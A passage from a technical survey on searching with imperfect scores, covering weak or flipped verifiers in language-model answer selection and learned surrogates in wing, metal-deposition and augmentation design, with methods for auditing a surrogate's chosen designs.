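Relevant highlights gave an average gain of 4.5 points, and random ones an average loss of 27. At those rates, a guide that gave relevant highlights on some questions and random ones on the rest would have to be relevant on about 86% of questions to break even. The true threshold may be lower, because some of the harm may come from the random highlights being isolated words, while the relevant ones were full sentences.

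### When guidance is worse than none

When a system uses an uninformative score only to make the final choice, that choice is effectively random, as with Hou's 50% flips and format check. The system also gives up the chance to use a majority vote instead.

How much that hurts accuracy depends on the problem. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of answers grows, the right answer almost always gets more votes than a wrong one if the model is more likely to write the right one, and almost never does if the model is less likely to write it. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) shows both outcomes on 472 GSM8K problems for which the model wrote some right and some wrong answers. On the 331 problems where most answers were right, voting was correct 99.7% of the time, a learned verifier 92.7% and a random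 pick 84.8%. On the other 141, voting was correct 19.3% of the time and a random pick 21.7%.

*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) notes that a verifier can beat a majority vote by finding right answers that are rare. The verifier does better overall only if these gains outweigh its mistakes on problems that the vote already gets right.

An uninformative score does more damage when it is used for pruning. Each finished answer is still as good on average as an unguided one, because random pruning favours neither good nor bad openings. But the search uses extra computing time and produces less varied answers. Suppose it keeps four paths, writes four continuations of each, and chooses four of the 16 at random. Any two survivors have a 3 in 15 chance of sharing a parent. After ten rounds, the chance that two survivors descend from the same original path is 1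 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

The search generates about as much text as 16 complete solutions but finishes only four. If the model is right 20% of the time, at least one of 16 independent solutions is right 97% of the time. With four independent solutions, the chance falls to 59%, and it is usually lower still if the four share an opening. A majority vote also becomes less useful when most of the solutions share an early mistake.

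An uninformative hint can make the generator's average answer worse than an unguided one, because the hint changes which answers the model writes. The random fragments and highlights show how large this loss can be. Whether a hint does harm depends on its accuracy and on how strongly the generator responds to it.

A score that is negatively correlated with the true reward does harm in all these uses. If Hou's grader reversed 70% of its verdicts, the formula gives a passing answer only a 10% chance of being correct, about half that of a random pick. Pruning repeats the damage at every step. A developer who knew that the correlation was reliably negative could reverse the score, so the danger is in failing to check the correlation. Reversing the score wouldn't help if the correlation were near zero, which can also occur when a learned simulator guides a design search.

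### Checks before use

To test a scorer that picks the final answer, developers can have the base model write N answers to each problem in a set with known solutions, then compare the scorer's picks with a random pick and a majority vote on the same answers. The test needs to use the same N as the planned search, because a scorer that helps with four answers may fail with a thousand.

The AUROC is a common summary of a scorer's accuracy. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it as the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5. With flipped verdicts, the AUROC is one minus the flip rate, so Hou's grader had an AUROC of about 0.70 at 30% flips and still did much worse than the vote. Developers should also calculate the AUROC separately for each problem, because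 a scorer that only recognises easy problems can have a high AUROC across a mixed set without being able to choose between two answers to the same problem.

Iyengar bounds how much a pass/fail verifier's false passes can lower the success rate, compared with a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. The loss is at most N times the average false-positive rate, where N is the number of answers. With 32 answers and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most 3.2 percentage points. With the same number of answers and a rate of 10%, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points, so it no longer limits the loss.

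*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) points out that a language model used as a verifier can beat the vote by solving the question itself, even if it doesn't judge the candidates well. Its tests on questions about videos included a control that restricted the verifier to scoring the given candidates. Weak verifiers also responded to an answer's position instead of the video, so developers should check whether shuffling the candidates changes the choice.

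The most direct way to check whether guided pruning helps is to run the same search with random choices and the same budget. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) did this for a search that builds programs from smaller parts. The random version kept all the rules about which parts fit together and lost only the scores. With five programs from each version, the guided search reached 77.6% accuracy and the random one 37.4%. The scores therefore raised accuracy well above what the rules achieved alone. For language models, developers should also compare the search with generating complete solutions without guidance, using the same computing time, because random pruning can be worse than no pruning.

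Testing direct guidance of the generator requires three versions: one without guidance, one with the real guidance and one with random guidance in the same form. Comparing the first two shows whether the guidance helps, and the third shows how much bad guidance could worsen the results. Starting the guided and unguided versions from the same random numbers makes the comparison more precise. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) compared 600 such pairs of generated crystal structures. It also checked the guidance network's output against exact values of the quantity that the network estimates. The slope had to lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and it was between 0.98 and 1.01. This check can detect a badly trained network, but not one trained towards the wrong goal.

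To detect a negative correlation, developers need true rewards for the answers that the search is likely to return. A random sample would include few of the top-scoring answers that best-of-N tends to pick, so developers should label mostly high-scoring answers.

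## Engineering design against a learned simulator

Labelling the highest-scoring candidates takes little time or computation when a program can check the answers, but much more for physical designs. In WingBench, the wing-design benchmark that Yang and colleagues released in November 2026, a full simulation of one wing takes about 30 processor-core hours on average. Engineers therefore often search with a *surrogate*, a learned model that predicts the result of a simulation or laboratory test. WingBench's surrogate takes about a second per wing. The full simulation is also a proxy for a wing in flight, but most of the studies below treat it as the true reward.

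### Ordinary training designs, extraordinary candidates

Most of the tested designs that a surrogate learns from are ordinary, but the search uses it to score exceptional ones.

Suppose a fan with blades of length x has a performance of 10x − x², and engineers have tested only lengths between 0 and 3. The best straight line through their results is 7x + 1.5, which explains 99% of the variation in the tests. Outside the tested range it goes badly wrong:

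| Blade length | Predicted performance | True performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 (longest tested) | 22.5 | 21 |
| 5 (true best) | 36.5 | 25 |
| 7 | 50.5 | 21 |
| 10 | 71.5 | 0 |

A search over lengths up to 10 picks the longest blades, which are worthless. This is an extremal effect, caused by the squared term that the line leaves out.

With many variables, almost every possible design is far from the data. WingBench describes a wing by 38 numbers, each rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1 across the wings in its dataset. A typical wing is about √38, or 6.2, units from the average wing. The search can set each number anywhere within 3.5 units of its average, and a random point in that space is about 12.5 units from the average wing.

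Engineers in other fields have met the same problem. *HFORD* (2026), on electronic components for millimetre-wave chips, uses the term "optimization illusion" for designs that meet their target according to the surrogate but miss it by a wide margin in full simulation, even though the surrogate was accurate on held-out designs. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026) describes a search for durable power modules. Its surrogate underestimated stress in the ceramic layer most for the designs with the lowest predicted stress, by about a quarter in the first round. The largest errors in a separate test set came from a corner of the design space that contained only one training design. Some of the error may come from the simulation, whose stress values changed by up to 16% when the researchers changed its grid.

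The harm also depends on how unusual the target is. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) compared search using only a surrogate with search using full simulation. Surrogate-only search did significantly worse when the goal was to block a band of frequencies, but about as well when the goal was to let a band through. The paper suggests that designs that let a band through were more common in the design space, so the search could succeed without leaving the region the training data covered.

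### WingBench

The goal in WingBench is to design a wing with a high lift-to-drag ratio at a given load. A wing's score is the geometric mean of its ratios at three speeds near the speed of sound. The full simulation uses computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which divides the air around the wing into a mesh of small cells and calculates the flow through them. A wing gets a score only if the mesh and all three flow calculations succeed. Each search can use up to 4,096 predictions from the surrogate, called AeroTransformer, and 32 CFD tests, run one at a time. It then recommends one wing.

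AeroTransformer was trained only on successful simulations, and it returns a score for every wing shape, including shapes that CFD cannot process. A search guided only by these scores therefore gets no signal to avoid such shapes. In the study, 4,009 of the 6,629 CFD requests produced no score.

Yang and colleagues give predicted and simulated scores side by side for a few selected runs, without an average over all wings. In two of them, an AI agent chose these wings:

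| Wing | Surrogate's score | CFD score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium load, first | 32.76 | 32.06 | 2% |
| Medium load, second | 35.70 | 33.15 | 8% |
| Low load, first | 20.64 | none (no valid mesh) | – |
| Low load, second | 18.30 | 16.04 | 14% |
| Low load, third | 19.08 | 15.74 | 21% |

In the low-load run, the surrogate ranked the three wings in the reverse of their true order, but in a high-load run it predicted 24.85 for a wing that scored 24.89.

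The main experiment compared five conventional search methods, with ten runs each per load. Three used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that samples a cloud of designs and moves the cloud towards the best ones. Another used differential evolution, which makes new designs from the differences between existing ones. The fifth, SMAC3, had no surrogate and learned only from its own CFD tests. Each cell shows how many of the ten recommended wings had a valid CFD score, followed by the average score of those that did:

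| Method | Low load | Medium load | High load |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES on the surrogate, then CFD tests of the top 32 | 0 | 4 (33.22) | 5 (32.12) |
| The same, with CFD results used to reorder a fixed shortlist | 0 | 4 (33.22) | 5 (32.12) |
| CMA-ES, with CFD results used to redirect the search | 6 (16.76) | 10 (33.04) | 10 (31.64) |
| Differential evolution, with CFD results used to redirect the search | 10 (17.52) | 10 (31.09) | 10 (27.05) |
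| SMAC3, no surrogate | 9 (10.56) | 7 (17.00) | 6 (12.82) |

At low load, relying on the surrogate alone was worse than using SMAC3, which had no surrogate. None of the surrogate-only method's 320 CFD tests produced a score, compared with 114 of 320 for SMAC3. At the other loads, the surrogate was less reliable than SMAC3 but led to wings with about twice the lift-to-drag ratio. Part of that improvement may be because SMAC3 started without the 62 earlier CFD results that the other methods could use.

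Reordering a fixed shortlist did not help, because the wings on it shared the same faults. The more successful methods used each CFD result to update two simple models, one that predicted the chance of a wing getting a valid score and one that predicted the surrogate's error. They then searched for wings with a high chance of a valid score and a high corrected score. They also added a small bonus for uncertainty, rather than the penalty a pessimistic method would apply, because another CFD test could expose a mistake.

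Models trained on earlier wings predicted failures poorly. Their AUROC was 0.65 to 0.71 on wings of the same kind, and 0.41 to 0.52, no better than guessing, on wings that the searches proposed at low load.

A wing that fails simulation is not necessarily bad. When Yang and colleagues remeshed 1,913 rejected wings with more layers of cells, 605 got an acceptable mesh. The CFD test is therefore also somewhat misspecified, since it favours wings that its automatic procedure meshes well.

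### Agents that fitted their own models

WingBench also tested agents built on the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agents could study the dataset, write code, run their own optimisers and train extra predictive models. After 32 CFD tests, the least constrained agent's best wings averaged 18.23, 33.04 and 30.24 at the three loads, close to or above the best conventional results. The comparison is loose because the agents and the conventional methods started with different information and had different amounts of computation.

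Extra models did not reliably improve an agent's choices. In one medium-load run, an agent's own predictor overestimated three wings in a row by about 12%, while AeroTransformer was within 0.5% each time. The agent noticed and stopped using its predictor to choose wings. In a high-load run, an agent's set of models underestimated the wing that scored 24.89, predicting 22.91, and such low predictions had helped to delay tests of a promising family of designs. An agent's new model learns from the same ordinary wings or from a few CFD results, so it has no advantage on unusual shapes.

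A simpler correction did better. After seeing in the table above that the predictions were too high at medium load, the agent subtracted about five points from each prediction for every unit of distance to the nearest wing in the dataset. The next two wings both scored 33.40, up from 33.15. The agent based the correction on only two results, so this is weak evidence that the penalty was the right size.

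### Three searches outside aerodynamics

In laser directed energy deposition, a laser builds up metal in parallel tracks, and the order of the tracks affects how much the part warps. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Bilevel World-Model Architecture for Scan-Order Optimisation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate on simulated track orders. On held-out cases, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with those from full simulation. They then used reinforcement learning to find orders that the surrogate rated highly. When they simulated the 32 most promising, the rank correlation for these orders was 0.28.

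With 32 cases, a true correlation of zero is still plausible. Some of the fall would occur even if the errors did not grow, because candidates with similarly high predictions are harder to rank than a broad sample. Still, accuracy on the held-out test did not indicate where the search would fail. The surrogate was most accurate on parts with 40 tracks, with a correlation of 0.95, but the best new order for those parts ranked only 147th among 206 existing ones. With 16 tracks, where the correlation was 0.79, the best new order ranked second among 78. Longer sequences are also harder to search, so the surrogate may not be the only cause of the poorer result.

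The second case involves a shortened evaluation. Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, looked for image transformations that improve image classifier training. They scored each candidate after one pass through the training data, then trained classifiers for 20 passes with the ten best candidates from each search. The brute-force search scored 6,000 combinations of standard transformations per dataset, while four other searches used language models to write 10 or 270 new ones.

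On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet classifier, the one-pass score had a rank correlation of −0.02 with final accuracy. Brute force had the highest average one-pass score of the five searches and the lowest average final accuracy. On another dataset, SVHN, the correlation was 0.76 and brute force ranked in the middle on both measures.

Shrestha and colleagues blame selection from thousands of noisy scores, but the standard transformations may simply be worse than the ones that language models wrote. They did not test their explanation by picking brute-force candidates at random and training them for 20 passes. If the correlation is also near zero among the brute-force candidates alone, choosing by score is about the same as choosing at random, which would favour the second explanation.

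The errors also look more like bias from stopping training early than noise. One-pass scores from two different classifiers had a correlation of 0.85 across the 6,000 combinations, so the scores are repeatable. But strong transformations slow early learning. TrivialAugment, a standard method, reached 46.7% accuracy after one pass, compared with 58.3% without augmentation. After 20 passes, it led by 80.4% to 76.6%. Training for longer should reduce this bias.

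In the third case, the simulation itself was noisy. In *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, Bian and Xie (2026) tried to reduce the cost of stocking four products with random demand. Their search method estimated which way to move by changing each variable slightly and running the simulation again. A neural surrogate suggested extra designs, which the method kept only if another simulation run confirmed an improvement.

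The noise was much larger than these differences, so a typical search ended where it started, with or without the surrogate. Changes to the search method then cut the cost by a median of 10.4 from a typical 222, mainly because each evaluation averaged ten runs. Adding the surrogate to the improved method gave no further reduction, to two decimal places. The search stopped so early that the surrogate made only 31 suggestions in 30 runs, so this result is weak evidence of how good its suggestions could be. A random search with the same budget found a design with a cost of 206.8, while the improved method reached a median of 211.6.

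### Staying close to known designs

One remedy is to stop the search from going far beyond the data. Brookes, Park and Listgarten did this in 2019 with a method called conditioning by adaptive sampling. It starts with a generator trained on known designs and shifts it towards designs with high predicted scores, while weighting each design by how plausible it is under the original generator.

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) changes the surrogate instead. During training, the method follows the surrogate's gradient to designs with high predicted scores, then penalizes those scores to help keep the surrogate from overestimating designs just outside the data.

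Both approaches involve a compromise. *Design-Bench* (2022), a set of test problems for design from a fixed dataset, notes that the best designs usually lie at the edge of the data, so a search that stays too close will miss them. The fan example shows the effect. Suppose the engineers subtract k × (x − 3)² from the predicted score of any blade longer than 3:

| Strength of the penalty, k | Chosen length | True performance |
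|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.75 | 24.9 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 22.8 |

With k = 2, the search nearly finds the true best fan. With a stronger penalty, it still finds a fan better than any in the data, but with a weaker one it fails completely. The engineers cannot determine the right k from the data on short blades.

Limits on the search can also exclude designs for which the surrogate's predictions are inconsistent with one another. *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (2026) did this by restricting the predicted lift of a vehicle flying straight ahead, a restriction that had no aerodynamic purpose.

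Later results suggest that training a surrogate conservatively does not guarantee that it will be reliable. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, trained surrogates to predict a low estimate, the 20th percentile, instead of the average. They then used each surrogate to choose from sets of candidates whose true values they knew. On one task, two surrogates had the same design and training procedure, but only one was reliable. With the other, the candidate chosen from a set of 100 fell short of its predicted value by more than the allowed margin 30% of the time. On another task, both surrogates were reliable.

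### Testing the winners

The most dependable remedy is to run the real test on the designs that score best on the surrogate. Bian and Xie tried their basic search method on 117 noise-free mathematical problems, and it solved 67 to high accuracy. It solved 84 when the surrogate suggested designs and a real evaluation had to confirm each one, but 65 when the surrogate's estimate of the slope replaced the real slope. The surrogate helped mostly by making up for a weak search method, since a standard solver without a neural network solved 103.

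Running real tests on the winning designs also shows where the surrogate needs correction. Ma and Zhao inflated the scores of some designs in artificial problems, then corrected the surrogate one design at a time. Correcting the designs with the highest predictions first made its choices reliable again after 50 to 530 corrections, while correcting designs at random did not succeed in any case within 6,400.

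They also warn against recording predictions as if they were measurements. In an example they construct, a program that does this becomes certain of the wrong design without running a single test, because it counts the surrogate's own predictions as evidence that the surrogate is right. Engineers can safely use predictions to choose what to test next, as long as they use only real results to pick the winning design and the value they report.

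### Auditing the surrogate's champions

Engineers often judge whether to trust a surrogate's choices by its R², the share of the variation in true values that its predictions explain. Ma and Zhao prove that R² can be close to 1 even when the surrogate makes the worst possible choice. Suppose 500 of 1,000 designs are worth 1 and the others are worth 0. A surrogate predicts every value exactly, except for one worthless design that it scores at 1.1. Its R² is 0.995, but it chooses that design. R² can also be very poor when the surrogate's choices are perfect, because R² depends on the scale of the scores.

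A surrogate should be judged by how it ranks designs. Suppose engineers accept any design whose true value is within ε of the best candidate's. A surrogate meets this standard on every possible set of candidates if and only if it never reverses the order of two designs whose true values differ by more than ε. A surrogate that reverses such a pair fails when those two are the only candidates. Conversely, a surrogate can choose a design more than ε worse than the best only by reversing the order of those two.

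An audit can test only a sample of designs, and a random sample can mislead. Suppose the surrogate badly overrates 1% of designs. A set of 100 candidates then has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them, and an overrated design may well win. To show by random testing that the winner is overrated at most 1% of the time, engineers would have to show that the surrogate overrates fewer than one design in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

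Ma and Zhao instead audit the *champions*, the designs that the surrogate picks. They draw a set of candidates as the search would, test only the one the surrogate picks, and repeat. If about 300 tests produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the surrogate overrates fewer than 1% of champions.

In their experiments, two surrogates of the same type overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random designs. But choosing from 1,000 candidates with the first surrogate never selected an overrated design, while choosing with the second always did. *Learning-Augmented Optimization for Strategic Two-Echelon Spare Parts Network Design* (2026) reports a milder version of this. A graph neural network predicted the value of candidates from the search better than a model built from decision trees did, and its advantage was larger among the candidates with the highest predicted scores.

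To check the ranking as well, Ma and Zhao compare each champion with one new random candidate and count how often the new candidate is better by more than ε. Across 432 surrogates, this rate had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with the value lost through the surrogates' choices. With only 120 rounds per audit, the correlation was still 0.80 to 0.94. The correlation between R² and lost value ranged in strength from 0.33 to 0.80. The three tasks involved choosing settings for machine-learning models or the structure of a neural network, so nobody has yet shown that the audit works as well on physical designs.

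Proving that the surrogate nearly always picks one of the best available designs takes many more tests. For sets of 100 candidates and a failure rate of at most 10%, the audit needs at least 5,990. Ma and Zhao prove that no other audit can use far fewer tests in the worst case. In the same experiments, proving only that champions meet their predicted values, or usually reach a fixed standard, took about 250 tests.

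### When an audited surrogate saves tests

If engineers have a fixed list of unrelated designs and must prove which is best, a surrogate cannot reduce the number of tests. Each design needs its own evidence, because the results for one give no information about another. The proof of this limit does not cover lists of similar designs, where one result can help predict the next.

A surrogate can save many tests when any sufficiently good design will do and new candidates are cheap to generate. Suppose one candidate in 100 is good enough. Random testing needs about 100 tests to find each good design. In Ma and Zhao's neural-network task, an audited surrogate chose the best of 100 candidates at a time, and about one choice in four was good enough, so each good design took about four tests. Training and auditing the surrogate took another 320 tests:

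| Good designs needed | Tests per good design | Saving compared with random testing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84 | 1.2 times fewer |
| 25 | 17 | 6 times fewer |
| 100 | 7 | 14 times fewer |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 23 times fewer |

A more efficient search that uses only real tests would reduce these savings. The audit also applies only to the surrogate the engineers tested and the kind of candidates they drew, so they need a new audit if they retrain the surrogate or change how the search generates candidates. Each time Ma and Zhao changed the goal in the neural-network task to accuracy on different images, a new audit of 120 tests was enough.

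An audit of that size would exceed the 32 CFD tests allowed in a single WingBench run. At the benchmark's average computing time per test, 120 tests would take about 3,600 core-hours. A team that needs one wing should therefore use its tests on promising candidates. A team that uses the same surrogate to design many similar wings could spread the audit's computing time over all of them.
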